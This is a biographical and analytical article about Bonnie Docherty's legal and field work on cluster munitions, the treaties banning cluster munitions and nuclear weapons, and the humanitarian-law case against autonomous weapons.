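# Bonnie Docherty: arms researcher at Human Rights Watch and clinical teacher at Harvard Law School

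## Who is Bonnie Docherty, and how did she become an arms lawyer?

Bonnie Docherty is an American lawyer who specialises in weapons and the protection of civilians in war. She is senior arms advisor at Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates abuses around the world. She also teaches at Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, where students do supervised human rights work for credit. She took part in the negotiations for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions and the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Since 2012 she has written much of the legal case for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

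An autonomous weapons system, which campaigners call a "killer robot", selects and attacks targets based on sensor data once someone has activated it, without a human choosing each target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same definition in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* and warns that such weapons are already spreading fast.

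Governments discuss these weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty with 128 states parties. The CCW restricts particular weapons through protocols, which are separate agreements attached to the main text. By 2002 its protocols covered weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, and blinding lasers. Any party may propose a new protocol, but decisions require consensus, so a single government can block one. Governments must also agree on the wording of decisions. In November 2026, as The New Indian Express reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), some objected to the word "negotiate" in a decision on autonomous weapons, and the conference settled on "elaborate".

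Docherty's name comes up regularly in these talks. On 1 September 2026 she addressed the Group of Governmental Experts, the body of CCW states that discusses autonomous weapons and drafts possible rules on them. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, she urged governments to adopt the group's draft text, or a stronger one, and then start negotiations. Governments had been discussing the subject under the CCW for 12 years. Human Rights Watch published her statement as *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

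### From journalism to law

The fullest account of Docherty's early career is a profile that Cara Solomon, communications manager for Harvard's Human Rights Program, wrote for Harvard Law School. The profile is about a colleague and admiring throughout, but its main dates match what Docherty and others have said elsewhere.

Docherty studied history and literature at Harvard College, according to *In the thick of it with Bonnie Docherty ’90*, a profile from Waynflete, her old school in Portland, Maine. She expected to go on to a doctorate but decided she would rather watch history happen, and spent three years as a journalist. At the Middlesex News, a Massachusetts newspaper, her job included covering an Army laboratory in Natick. When the Department of Defense offered reporters places with the peacekeepers in Bosnia in 1998, she lobbied her editor to send her.

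The trip lasted ten days. Docherty worked with a translator for the first time, interviewed victims of human rights abuses, went on patrol with soldiers and saw what weapons leave behind after a war. She interviewed one Air Force pilot in a pitch-dark cockpit, spacing out her notes and turning the pages often, hoping she could read them later. She had already applied to law school, partly because she was tired of asking other people her legal questions. Her acceptance letter came the week she left for Bosnia.

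She entered Harvard Law School in 1998 and earned her law degree (J.D.) in 2001. In *A Q&A with Bonnie Docherty*, an October 2019 interview with the school, she recalled that visiting professors did most of the teaching in international and humanitarian law, and that students had no hands-on work in the field of the kind the school now offers. She spent the summer after her first year with Article 19, an organisation that defends freedom of expression.

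After graduation she won a fellowship at Human Rights Watch. Her start date, set in advance, was 12 September 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, and six months into the fellowship Docherty was there, investigating where the bombs had fallen.

### How the field investigations work

Human Rights Watch sent Docherty, the military analyst William Arkin and the researcher Reuben Brigety to Afghanistan from 9 March to 3 April 2002. They visited more than 250 sites. The organisation published the results on cluster bombs as *Fatally Flawed* (2002). According to its acknowledgments, Docherty researched and wrote the report, and all three did the fieldwork.

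A cluster munition scatters many bomblets over a wide area. The main American models in Afghanistan each held 202 bomblets, about the size of soda cans, which could spread over an oval as large as 123 by 244 metres. Some bomblets fail to explode when they land. Much like landmines, these duds can kill anyone who disturbs them.

Before leaving home, the researchers gathered press accounts of cluster strikes and obtained the list of strike locations that the United States had given the United Nations to help with clearance. They put both into a mapping database and used it to choose which places to visit. At each site they took satellite coordinates, photographed the damage and examined the debris, which can often be used to identify the model of bomb. They asked witnesses when the strike came, who had died and what harm the duds had caused since. Mine clearance groups shared casualty records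 and guided them to sites that were in neither the press accounts nor the American documents. Back in the United States, Human Rights Watch put questions to the State Department, the Department of Defense, the Navy and the Air Force.

These kinds of evidence complement each other, since a relative can name the dead but may not know which weapon killed them, and fragments identify only the weapon.

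*Fatally Flawed* reports that the United States had dropped about 1,228 cluster bombs, containing 248,056 bomblets, by March 2002. The team confirmed that at least 25 civilians had died during strikes, but it was looking for patterns and did not try to find every casualty. By November 2002, duds had killed or injured at least 127 more civilians and two deminers. On 24 March, while the team was in the country, one of these duds killed a 15-year-old boy named Ramin in a park north of Herat and injured four others on their way to a picnic, including a five-year-old. UN officials said that American special forces had cleared the surface of the field but not the soil beneath it, and had left no warning.

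The next step is to apply international humanitarian law, or the law of armed conflict, which limits how wars may be fought and protects civilians. It does not make every civilian death a crime. Under the rule of distinction, armed forces must tell civilians from combatants and direct their attacks only at military objectives. An attack that fails to do this is indiscriminate and unlawful. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the commander anticipates. Armed forces must also take all feasible precautions to spare civilians when they choose weapons and methods, so an attack on a lawful target may still be unlawful if a less harmful weapon was available.

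Docherty applied each rule to the cluster bomb. She argued that nobody can aim one at a particular soldier or tank, so dropping it on a village to kill scattered fighters resembles carpet bombing a city to destroy separate bases, which humanitarian law forbids. On proportionality, she argued that the calculation should include the people whom duds kill later as well as those who die in the strike. An informal US Air Force legal paper from 2001 supported her on this point, accepting that duds are reasonably foreseeable and that the dud rate belongs in the calculation. Human Rights Watch wanted to go further and presume that any cluster strike on a populated area is indiscriminate unless the military can prove otherwise. No court or treaty had adopted this proposed reading of the law.

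This method is weak at judging proportionality, which depends on what a commander expected before the attack. Investigators who arrive months later can document the harm but seldom see the intelligence behind the decision. At Qala Shater, a village near Herat, the United Nations reported nine deaths from a strike in October 2001. American officials confirmed that they were using cluster bombs in Afghanistan but would not discuss that strike. Docherty's conclusions were accordingly cautious. She found that the United States had not intentionally targeted civilians, that some of its cluster attacks "could be interpreted as indiscriminate", and that in some cases it had failed to take all feasible precautions. She proposed a new CCW protocol to regulate the weapon rather than ban it, and a suspension of its use until manufacturers could cut the dud rate dramatically.

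A year later, in April and May 2003, Human Rights Watch sent a five-week mission to Iraq, and Docherty was in Baghdad three weeks after the city fell. The researchers visited dozens of battlefields and bombsites between Basra and Baghdad and collected more than 200 interviews with civilians, doctors, coalition troops and others, some of which appear in Human Rights Watch's *Accounts From ‘Off Target’* (2003). The main report, *Off Target* (2003), names only the organisation on its title page, but the University of Halle's library catalogue lists Docherty as the author. The ICRC has since reprinted the report's chapter on the air war as teaching material, in *Conduct of the air war*, with a notice that the ICRC does not endorse the views in its case studies.

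Two practices drew most of the criticism. One was the use of cluster munitions in populated areas, which caused more civilian casualties than any other factor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Notes Toll of Cluster Bombs, Strikes in Iraq*. The other was a series of 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders whom American forces tried to locate by intercepting satellite telephone calls. Those strikes killed dozens of civilians and none of the intended targets. According to Human Rights Watch's *U.S.: Hundreds of Civilian Deaths in Iraq Were Preventable* (2003), American forces could locate a target only to within a radius of 100 metres, an area of about three hectares that would contain many homes in a city. A spokesman for US Central Command replied that the military had used a precise method and "extreme caution" in choosing targets.

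RFE/RL (2003) reported that Docherty's advice on these strikes was to get better intelligence or not carry them out at all. She also said that American troops had used cluster munitions against Iraqi mortars, which were often in residential areas, because they lacked conventional artillery with enough range. With longer-range guns, she said, they could have hit the mortars more precisely and killed fewer civilians. Kenneth Roth, then the executive director of Human Rights Watch, accepted that coalition forces had generally tried to avoid killing civilians. The charge against them was therefore mainly about precautions, including what they knew and which weapons they chose, and much less about intent.

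She later investigated the conduct of war in Gaza, Georgia, Israel, Lebanon, Libya and Ukraine, according to her Human Rights Watch staff page, *Bonnie Docherty*.

### Teaching at Harvard

In 2005 Docherty applied to be a clinical fellow at the International Human Rights Clinic. She interviewed on a rented mobile phone during a layover on her way to a three-week mission in Darfur. She got the job, cut her work at Human Rights Watch to part-time, and began with eight projects, 16 students and very little teaching experience.

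Students in a law school clinic learn by doing real work under supervision, much as trainee doctors do on a ward. In *International Human Rights Clinic*, Harvard Law School describes small teams that meet their supervisor for at least two hours a week and usually produce some written work each week. Students also take a seminar with case studies and role plays. Their clinical work, mostly for partner organisations outside the university, includes interviewing witnesses, drafting reports and legal briefs, and presenting findings to international bodies.

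Some of Docherty's students went with her to Lebanon to investigate cluster munitions, to Nepal to record the needs of civilian victims of its armed conflict, and to Ukraine to study the effects of explosive weapons in towns. Others stayed up all night with her before CCW meetings to go through treaty language line by line, or prepared talks on autonomous weapons for United Nations events.

Much of the resulting writing has several authors. *Commitment to Civilians* (2019), by Jillian Rafferty, Docherty and three others, compares existing political declarations on armed conflict and identifies seven components they share, to guide governments drafting a new declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas. Rafferty, a former student of the clinic, now supervises students in a similar clinic at Duke University.

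Solomon counted roughly 40 alumni who call themselves "the Bonnie mafia". Nicolette Boehland, who graduated in 2013, became a researcher at Amnesty International and documented torture and mass hangings in a Syrian prison. She told Solomon that after 50 interviews she sat among her notes with a different highlighter for each fact she was trying to establish, as Docherty had taught her. Chris Rogers, who graduated in 2009, attended the signing of the cluster munitions treaty in Oslo as a student and later worked on policy at the Open Society Foundations. Steve Goose, who headed the Arms Division at Human Rights Watch, ranked Docherty at the top among lawyers working on cluster munitions and killer robots. Goose was a longtime colleague of hers, though, and Solomon interviewed no critics.

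Published accounts differ on Docherty's titles. According to Waynflete, she became associate director when she joined the clinic in 2005, which is too early. In September 2009 the University of Northern British Columbia still listed her as a lecturer and clinical instructor on a poster for a talk in its *Global Friday* (2009) series. Solomon wrote that she had been promoted to associate director of armed conflict and civilian protection "this spring" and had worked on disarmament for 16 years, which puts the promotion in 2017 if the 16 years are counted from 2001. In November 2026 the clinic listed her as one of two associate directors and as a lecturer on law. At Human Rights Watch she was for many years a senior researcher in the Arms Division, a title some biographies still use. She is now senior arms advisor in its Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division.

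Her third current post is director of the Armed Conflict and Civilian Protection Initiative, which she founded within the International Human Rights Clinic. The clinic announced the Initiative in connection with a conference that opened on 5 March 2018. Docherty said in the 2019 interview that she wanted to support organisations working to reduce the harm of war, and to give students a clearer way into the profession than she had found. In *The Armed Conflict & Civilian Protection Initiative*, the clinic divides the work into advocacy, training future leaders, and innovation. The Initiative pairs students with alumni who work in the field, trains them to interview people in conflict zones and document weapons use from open sources, and brings disarmament coalitions together once or twice a year to coordinate their campaigns.

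Most of those coalitions practise humanitarian disarmament, an approach to arms treaties that aims first to prevent and repair human suffering rather than to balance power between states. Negotiators concerned with the balance of power ask how many weapons each side holds and whether the other side can verify the number, while Docherty starts with what a weapon does to the people near it. Under her approach, interviews from a bombed village become evidence in a treaty negotiation, and governments can owe duties to people a weapon has already injured.

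## What did she do in the campaigns against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons?

In 2002, after investigating the use of cluster munitions in Afghanistan, Docherty asked governments to regulate them. By 2009, three wars later, she said that "responsible use" was a myth and that only a comprehensive ban would work, according to The Messenger, a newspaper in Georgia. She had by then helped negotiate such a ban, the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. Parts of it reappeared in the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

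### What she found in four wars

Armies developed modern cluster munitions for the Cold War, when they expected to face large formations of tanks and soldiers. Docherty explained in *Breaking New Ground* (2009), an article in Human Rights Quarterly, that one weapon can cover an airfield or a moving column. In a town, it also covers houses. The American army's standard rocket volley in Iraq released 3,864 submunitions, or bomblets, over a circle one kilometre in radius, according to *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War*, a chapter of Human Rights Watch's 2003 report *Off Target*. About 16 percent of these fail to explode, so each volley leaves some 600 duds.

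Most people who set off duds are doing ordinary work. In Afghanistan they were often shepherds, farmers ploughing, or children gathering wood. According to clearance records that Human Rights Watch obtained, cluster duds killed 20 civilians and injured 25 around Herat in the first nine months of the war, while landmines killed three and injured 11. Duds also keep farmers out of their fields, so a village can lose its harvest even if nobody is hurt.

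American forces in Afghanistan had a new tail kit for cluster bombs that corrected for wind. By their own estimate, it cut the radius of the area a bomb covered from 458 metres to 183. Docherty acknowledged the progress since NATO's 1999 campaign in Yugoslavia but found that American aircraft had again dropped cluster bombs on populated places. In December 2002, with war in Iraq approaching, she urged the United States at the very least never to use them near inhabited towns, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Bombs Killed Civilians in Afghanistan* (2002).

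The US Air Force used fewer cluster bombs in Iraqi towns, but the Army fired tens of thousands of submunitions into populated areas. Human Rights Watch estimated that American and British forces used almost 13,000 cluster munitions in all, which killed or wounded more than 1,000 civilians. *Off Target* credits Docherty and Garlasco, a military analyst at the organisation, as its authors. Every household they visited in Nadir, a slum in the city of al-Hilla, had suffered injury or damage from a strike on 31 March 2003. Local elders counted 38 dead and 156 injured, while the organisation's press release reported at least 33 dead and 109 injured in al-Hilla that day.

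These strikes had gone through careful checks. One American division programmed its artillery with a list of 12,700 sites that it could hit only with a manual override, and sent 16 lawyers into the field to review proposed strikes. But when Iraqi guns opened fire, the Americans often located them by radar, which cannot detect civilians, and relied on pre-war population figures. The division's chief lawyer said he tried to limit cluster strikes on populated areas to the night. "I was hoping kids were hunkered down," he told the researchers. Docherty and Garlasco concluded that most of the strikes they described probably had legitimate military targets. Their findings weaken the idea that better procedures would be enough to protect civilians, at least with the ground-launched cluster munitions that armies had in 2003.

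Israel's war with Hezbollah in July and August 2006 involved the heaviest use of cluster munitions since the 1991 Gulf War. According to Human Rights Watch, United Nations clearance experts estimated that Israel fired between 2.6 and 4 million submunitions into south Lebanon. About 90 percent of the strikes came in the last 72 hours of the war, after the Security Council called for a ceasefire. By January 2008, unexploded submunitions had killed or injured 192 civilians and 29 deminers. UN officials first estimated that about a million unexploded submunitions remained, but deminers later halved that estimate.

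Docherty wrote Human Rights Watch's *Flooding South Lebanon* (2008) with Garlasco and Steve Goose. Two students from the Harvard clinic, Thomas Becker and Stacy Humes-Schulz, joined the field research and contributed to the text. The report accuses Israel of indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, some of them possibly war crimes. The researchers found clear evidence of Hezbollah forces in only one of more than 40 towns and villages. The authors admitted that this evidence was incomplete, because most residents had fled or were sheltering indoors and might not have seen fighters nearby. The timing of the attacks is stronger evidence, because Israel knew that a ceasefire would bring families back to the contaminated villages. One Israeli commander told the newspaper Ha'aretz that "we covered entire towns in cluster bombs".

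Israel replied that it had aimed only at legitimate targets, mostly in open country, that it had fired near houses only at sites Hezbollah was launching rockets from, and that it had warned residents to leave. Israel and Human Rights Watch also judged proportionality differently. Israel weighed civilian harm against the military advantage of the whole operation, while Human Rights Watch weighed it against the advantage of each attack and counted the later victims of duds. An internal Israeli inquiry cleared the army in December 2007. Two UN inquiries found that Israel's use of the weapon contradicted the principles of distinction and proportionality.

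The fourth investigation followed the war between Russia and Georgia in August 2008, less than three months after governments agreed on the text of the ban. Docherty wrote Human Rights Watch's *A Dying Practice* (2009), again with contributions from two clinic students. She reported at least 16 civilians killed and 54 injured. Russian attacks on Gori, Ruisi and Variani caused 12 of the deaths. Russia denied using cluster munitions. Georgia admitted using them but said it had fired only at Russian forces further north, and could not explain why its submunitions lay in nine of its own towns and villages. Many had landed short of the rockets' minimum range, and more of them had failed than exploded. Docherty thought the reason might be a massive malfunction, which would mean that even an army that chose its targets lawfully could have scattered duds among its own citizens.

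### The Oslo Process

Seven governments proposed banning cluster munitions in 1974, without success. In 2003 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, but it covers only weapons that have failed or been abandoned, and it qualifies many of its duties with phrases such as "where feasible". Docherty attended CCW meetings on the subject for seven years. In *The Time Is Now*, a 2007 article in the Harvard Human Rights Journal, she argued that existing humanitarian law had failed to prevent harm from cluster munitions in conflicts from Vietnam to Lebanon and that governments needed a separate convention.

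The CCW held a review conference in November 2006, three months after the war in Lebanon. Nearly 30 governments asked for a mandate to negotiate on cluster munitions, but the conference could not reach consensus. Norway then announced talks outside the CCW in which no single government could block a treaty. In February 2007, 46 governments met in Oslo and promised that by the end of 2008 they would ban cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians". Conferences followed in Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin.

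The Oslo wording left open whether some models might be acceptable. Field evidence mattered to that question because governments that wanted to keep a model had to explain why it would perform better than those used in Iraq and Lebanon. Human Rights Watch was also still moving towards a complete ban. In *Flooding South Lebanon*, it called for a ban on "unreliable and inaccurate" cluster munitions and for governments to prove that any others were safe enough.

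Docherty presented the Lebanon report in Wellington in February 2008, Ynetnews reported, as diplomats were gathering there for the negotiations. That week she also addressed the conference on whether countries that had used cluster munitions in the past should help clear them. A memorandum she had co-written and supervised answered the objection that a treaty should not impose duties for acts that were lawful at the time. It noted that governments may agree to accept such duties, and that American environmental law already makes polluters clean up contamination from before the law existed.

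Delegates accepted part of this argument. Article 4(4) of the convention covers duds left before the treaty took effect, but states that used the weapons are only "strongly encouraged" to help with clearance. An earlier draft had said they "shall" help. Docherty called it the first clause of its kind in a weapons treaty. It is the clause most easily traced to her work, although she was speaking for both Human Rights Watch and the Cluster Munition Coalition, an alliance of about 300 organisations.

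Docherty lobbied governments and gave legal advice throughout the negotiations. The Harvard Law School profile describes her as the legal expert behind the campaign for a total ban, but the coalition had other leading advocates. Richard Moyes of the British group Landmine Action led its work on definitions in Dublin, and Kenneth Rutherford, co-founder of Survivor Corps, led its work on help for victims.

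On 30 May 2008 the Dublin conference adopted the convention without objection. In her commentary *Cluster munitions convention is an international humanitarian law milestone*, written soon afterwards, Docherty (2008) put the number of participating states at 111. Her later article gives 107, based on the official list of delegates. Ninety-four countries signed the convention in Oslo that December, and it entered into force on 1 August 2010.

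### What the convention requires

Under Article 1, a country that joins may never use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions, or help anyone else to do so. The definition excludes munitions that dispense flares or smoke, serve only for air defence, or produce electrical effects. Any other weapon with explosive submunitions is exempt only if it meets five conditions: it holds fewer than ten submunitions, and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to find and attack a single target, can destroy itself electronically, and can deactivate itself electronically. Docherty knew of only three existing munitions that met all five, each with two submunitions. She would have preferred no exclusions, but the ban covered every cluster munition, as the treaty defines the term, that armies had used in war.

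The convention also requires countries to destroy their stockpiles, clear contaminated land, teach people about the danger of duds, and report on their progress. Docherty considered Article 5, on victims, the treaty's greatest advance. It requires a government to give victims under its jurisdiction medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support, and to provide for their social and economic inclusion. "Victims" includes the families and communities of people the weapon killed or injured. The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel mines had asked for such help only from countries "in a position to do so", which let poor and heavily bombed countries excuse themselves.

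The drawback of this arrangement is that the government of a bombed country has the strongest duty to its victims, while the country that dropped the bombs is only encouraged to help clear them. Docherty defended this division by arguing that human rights law makes each state responsible for the people in its care. Other parties that are able to contribute must do so, but how much victims receive still depends on what those parties choose to give.

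### Joint operations with countries outside the treaty

The most disputed provision is Article 21, which negotiators added in Dublin. Allies of the United States wanted assurance that their soldiers could serve alongside American forces, which remained free to use cluster munitions. The article's opening paragraphs require parties to encourage other countries to join and to discourage them from using the weapon. Paragraph 3 allows parties, "notwithstanding" Article 1, to take part in military operations with countries that might do what the treaty forbids.

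Docherty warned in 2009 that this paragraph could contradict the rest of the treaty, depending on how governments interpreted it. She and Human Rights Watch favour a reading that protects a soldier who merely takes part in a joint operation but keeps the ban on assistance. Under that reading, an officer could serve in a joint headquarters but not help plan a cluster munition strike, and a government could not let an ally store the weapons on its soil. If the paragraph lifted that ban, a government would have to discourage its ally from using cluster munitions but could still help it use them.

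Australia and Canada have taken the opposite view and written broad exceptions for joint operations into their national laws. Their reading rests on the word "notwithstanding" and on paragraph 4, which lists what remains forbidden during joint operations. The list includes using, producing and transferring the weapon, and expressly requesting its use where the choice of munitions is exclusively the party's own, but it does not mention other forms of assistance. Their textual argument is serious, but Docherty's reading fits better with the treaty's purpose and with the words "never under any circumstances" in Article 1, and no court has settled the matter.

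### From cluster munitions to nuclear weapons

Docherty drew a general model from the campaign. In *Ending Civilian Suffering*, she argued that the cluster convention had made humanitarian disarmament an accepted form of international law. This kind of treaty combines an absolute ban with duties to repair the harm already done, and willing governments negotiate it with campaigners and survivors taking part. Writing for Human Rights Watch (2023), she said that attention to human suffering had made it easier for countries to look beyond their national interests.

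Agreement was also easier because some of the largest military powers stayed away. The United States, Russia and China preferred a much weaker treaty under the CCW, and were still pursuing one in April 2009, according to Human Rights Watch (2009). Docherty acknowledged that such a treaty might attract countries that would not join the ban. Campaigners opposed it because it would have given governments a respectable alternative and weakened the stigma on the weapon. The CCW talks failed in 2011, so countries that had not joined the convention were left without a new treaty.

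In 2009 Docherty suggested that the cluster munitions convention could serve as a precedent for treaties on weapons whose by-products poison the environment, which might then require clean-up as well as a ban. In 2017 she argued for this at the United Nations in New York, where governments were negotiating the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. She advised the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition that won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and successfully advocated for specific provisions, according to the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Bonnie Docherty, JD*. She and her clinic students concentrated on help for victims and on the environment.

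Governments adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017. It bans developing, testing, producing, possessing, using and threatening to use nuclear weapons. Article 6 requires each party to assist people under its jurisdiction who have been affected by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. Its wording is almost the same as that of Article 5 of the cluster convention. Each party must also take "necessary and appropriate measures" towards cleaning up contaminated areas under its control. These duties apply even if another country carried out the tests.

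Article 7 requires every party to cooperate with the others, and those able to do so must give affected countries technical, material and financial help. A party that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to help affected parties assist their victims and clean up the environment. On paper this is stronger than the cluster convention, which only encourages former users to help, and it extends their responsibility to victims, as Docherty had proposed in 2009.

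The main objection to the treaty is that no nuclear-armed state has joined it, so it has not eliminated any warheads, and its obligations for countries that have tested nuclear weapons do not bind any country that has them today. The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they never intended to join, because a ban was incompatible with nuclear deterrence. Supporters reply that the treaty stigmatises nuclear weapons, which can change the behaviour of banks, allies and eventually governments that have not joined.

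The cluster munitions campaign offers only limited support for that reply. More than two-thirds of the countries that had used, produced or stockpiled cluster munitions attended at least some of the Oslo Process meetings, but no nuclear-armed state took part in the 2017 negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. The case for helping victims does not depend on nuclear-armed states joining the treaty. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, are both parties and can ask the other parties for assistance. But there is less money for that assistance without the countries that carried out the tests.

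### Incendiary and explosive weapons

Docherty has also worked on incendiary weapons, which set fires or burn people. The CCW protocol on them covers only munitions "primarily designed" for that purpose, which leaves out many that contain white phosphorus, which armies use to make smoke but which also causes terrible burns. The protocol also has weaker rules for weapons fired from the ground than for those dropped from the air. She has argued for closing both gaps, including in *They Burn Through Everything*, a report that Human Rights Watch lists under her name. In 2022, campaigners won a legally non-binding political declaration on explosive weapons such as artillery shells and large bombs. They had not sought a ban, and governments promised to restrict the use of these weapons in populated areas where it could be expected to harm civilians. According to Docherty's biography as a Human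 Rights Watch advisor, her fact-finding and legal analysis contributed to the declaration.

### The two treaties in 2026

The cluster convention has more than 110 parties but has come under strain. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023. None of the three has joined the treaty. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first party to leave, citing the military threat from Russia. Laos, where American cluster bombs from the Vietnam War still kill people, was chosen to preside over the convention's third review conference, which was due in 2026.

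The nuclear treaty entered into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties. They held their last regular meeting in New York in March 2025 and scheduled their first review conference there for 30 November to 4 December 2026. They had not settled how to pay for the work under Articles 6 and 7, but had been discussing an international trust fund for victims and contaminated land.

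## How did she come to lead legal work against autonomous weapons, and what is her case?

Docherty's earlier reports began with people a weapon had already killed or injured. *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published on 19 November 2012, dealt with a weapon she acknowledged did not yet exist. She had no strike sites to visit, so she worked from military plans, humanitarian law and the writings of roboticists.

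Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, had encouraged the two organisations to take up the subject. Docherty researched and wrote the report. Two clinic students, Julia Fitzpatrick and Trevor Keck, helped with the research and writing, and Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at Sheffield, reviewed the technical content.

Docherty sorted robotic weapons by how involved a person is in each attack. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. If the human is "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks targets itself, but a supervisor can override it. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" needs no human input after launch. Her term "fully autonomous weapon" covered out-of-the-loop weapons and on-the-loop weapons whose supervisors have too little time to intervene. The operator of one American system that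 shoots down rockets and mortar shells had about half a second to override the computer.

She asked governments to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. She also wanted early legal reviews of any technology that could lead to them, and a code of conduct for roboticists. She told Harvard Law School that it was important to act early because countries become harder to persuade as they invest more. Such a ban had one precedent, set in 1995 when the parties to the CCW banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them.

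Others had warned about autonomous weapons before her. On the day Human Rights Watch published its report, the academic blog Duck of Minerva noted that the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, had proposed a norm against such weapons in 2010. The British organisation Article 36 had called for a ban in April 2012. Human Rights Watch was much larger, and its report brought the subject to a wider public.

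In April 2013 a coalition of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Human Rights Watch co-founded and coordinated it, but the organiser was Docherty's colleague Mary Wareham. In *Presentation to PIR Center Conference on Emerging Technologies*, Wareham (2016) described coordinating the coalition of more than 60 groups on Human Rights Watch's behalf. Docherty attended the launch, wrote legal analysis and spoke for Human Rights Watch at the United Nations. In a Geneva statement that Human Rights Watch (2018) published, Docherty herself named Wareham as the campaign's global coordinator.

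### Distinction and proportionality

Docherty's first argument was that a machine could not reliably follow the rules that protect civilians. Many fighters now wear no uniform, so soldiers often have to judge people's intentions from their behaviour. In her example, two children are playing with toy guns close to a soldier, and their frightened mother runs towards them, shouting. The soldier could recognise her fear and see that the children were only playing, but a robot might register one person running towards it and two others carrying weapons.

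To illustrate proportionality, she imagined an autonomous aircraft that finds an enemy leader in a city, where cars come and go and a school bus may drive into the area. The software would have to keep revising its estimate of civilian deaths and weigh that estimate against the value of killing the leader, which may change from week to week. Courts ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have done, and Docherty argued that nobody can reduce that standard to a formula.

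Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed such a formula, which he called an "ethical governor". The software would check a planned attack against a list of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the target is a combatant, and block any attack that failed one. It would then estimate the military value of the strike and the likely harm to civilians, and permit fire only if the balance between them was acceptable. Arkin thought robots might eventually follow the law better than soldiers, because fear, anger and self-preservation would not affect them. Docherty replied that soldiers also feel compassion, and may hold their fire even where the law would let them shoot.

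Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, answered *Losing Humanity* in the Harvard National Security Journal in 2013. He argued that software could already do far more than spot a person or an object, and that it could estimate the risk to civilians near a target. He doubted that it would assess military advantage well in the near future, but thought this possible in theory. Docherty took up his objections in *Making the Case* (2016), which answers 16 arguments against a ban. She was its lead writer and editor, and the students Joseph Crupi, Anna Khalfaoui and Lan Mei made major contributions.

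Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, an American military lawyer, also disputed that the machine would make the legal judgment. They argued that the people who send the weapon out make that judgment, only earlier than usual. Docherty answered that proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of attack. A commander who launches a weapon in the morning cannot weigh the danger to a bus that arrives in the afternoon. Her answer is strong for a weapon that searches a town for hours, but much weaker for one that spends a few minutes over open sea.

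Her claims about technology have become more cautious. In 2012 she wrote that fully autonomous weapons "would be incapable" of meeting the legal standards, and in 2016 that they would probably be unable to do so reliably. Her best-known example, children with toy guns, no longer marks a clear limit on what machines can recognise, because AI models can now describe a photograph of such a scene. Reliable recognition is harder in smoke, at long range and against an enemy trying to deceive the sensors.

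It also remains unclear whether autonomous weapons would harm more civilians than human soldiers do. Docherty's work in Iraq showed that trained officers with access to lawyers fired cluster munitions into inhabited neighbourhoods. If a machine harmed fewer civilians than such officers, her argument from distinction and proportionality would be much weaker, and the case for a ban would depend more on her other arguments.

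Some critics would permit the weapons only when few civilians are at risk, such as in deserts, under water or against incoming rockets. Docherty replied that defenders of cluster munitions had also talked about lone targets in the desert, and that armies then used those weapons in towns. That history supports her implied prediction that armies would use autonomous weapons near civilians too, but it does not make a strike in an empty desert unlawful.

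### Who would answer for an unlawful killing?

Docherty expanded a short chapter of *Losing Humanity* into *Mind the Gap* (2015), which she wrote and edited with significant contributions from the students Avery Halfon and Dean Rosenberg. She argued that autonomous weapons would create an accountability gap, because courts could not fairly or effectively hold any person responsible for unlawful harm the weapons caused.

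Suppose an army launches an autonomous aircraft to destroy tanks on a road, and the aircraft instead attacks a line of refugees on tractors. Nobody intended or foresaw this. An attack directed at civilians is the physical part of a war crime, but a crime also requires a guilty state of mind, which a machine does not have. Even if it did, international criminal courts can try only humans, so prosecutors must look for a responsible person.

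They might start with the operator who activated the aircraft. But the operator meant to destroy tanks and had no reason to expect an attack on refugees, so the intent needed for a conviction is missing. A court could convict an operator who had launched the aircraft to kill civilians.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors are liable for a subordinate's crime, even if they did not order it, when they knew or had reason to know of it, had effective control over the subordinate, and failed to prevent or punish the crime. The doctrine does not cover the actions of an autonomous weapon because a machine cannot commit a crime.

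If a court waived that requirement, prosecutors would still have to prove knowledge, meaning that the commander had information alarming enough to call for further inquiry. An earlier attack on civilians by the same aircraft might be enough, but Docherty asked whether one machine's error would put commanders on notice about every machine with the same software. Commanders might also lack effective control if the aircraft acted too fast for anyone to stop it or lost its radio link.

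The programmer is as hard to convict as the operator, and again intent is missing. Several people would probably have written the software, and each could blame the others or the operator.

Survivors would be more likely to sue the manufacturer for damages than to see it prosecuted. Docherty examined this option mainly under American law, which is unusually favorable to plaintiffs. A military contractor is immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the company did not hide a known danger. Another immunity covers wartime combat. Even without these protections, survivors would have to prove that the weapon was defective, which would be difficult if its software had worked as designed in a situation nobody had foreseen. To prove that the design was defective, they might have to identify a safer alternative, and there may be no similar weapon for comparison.

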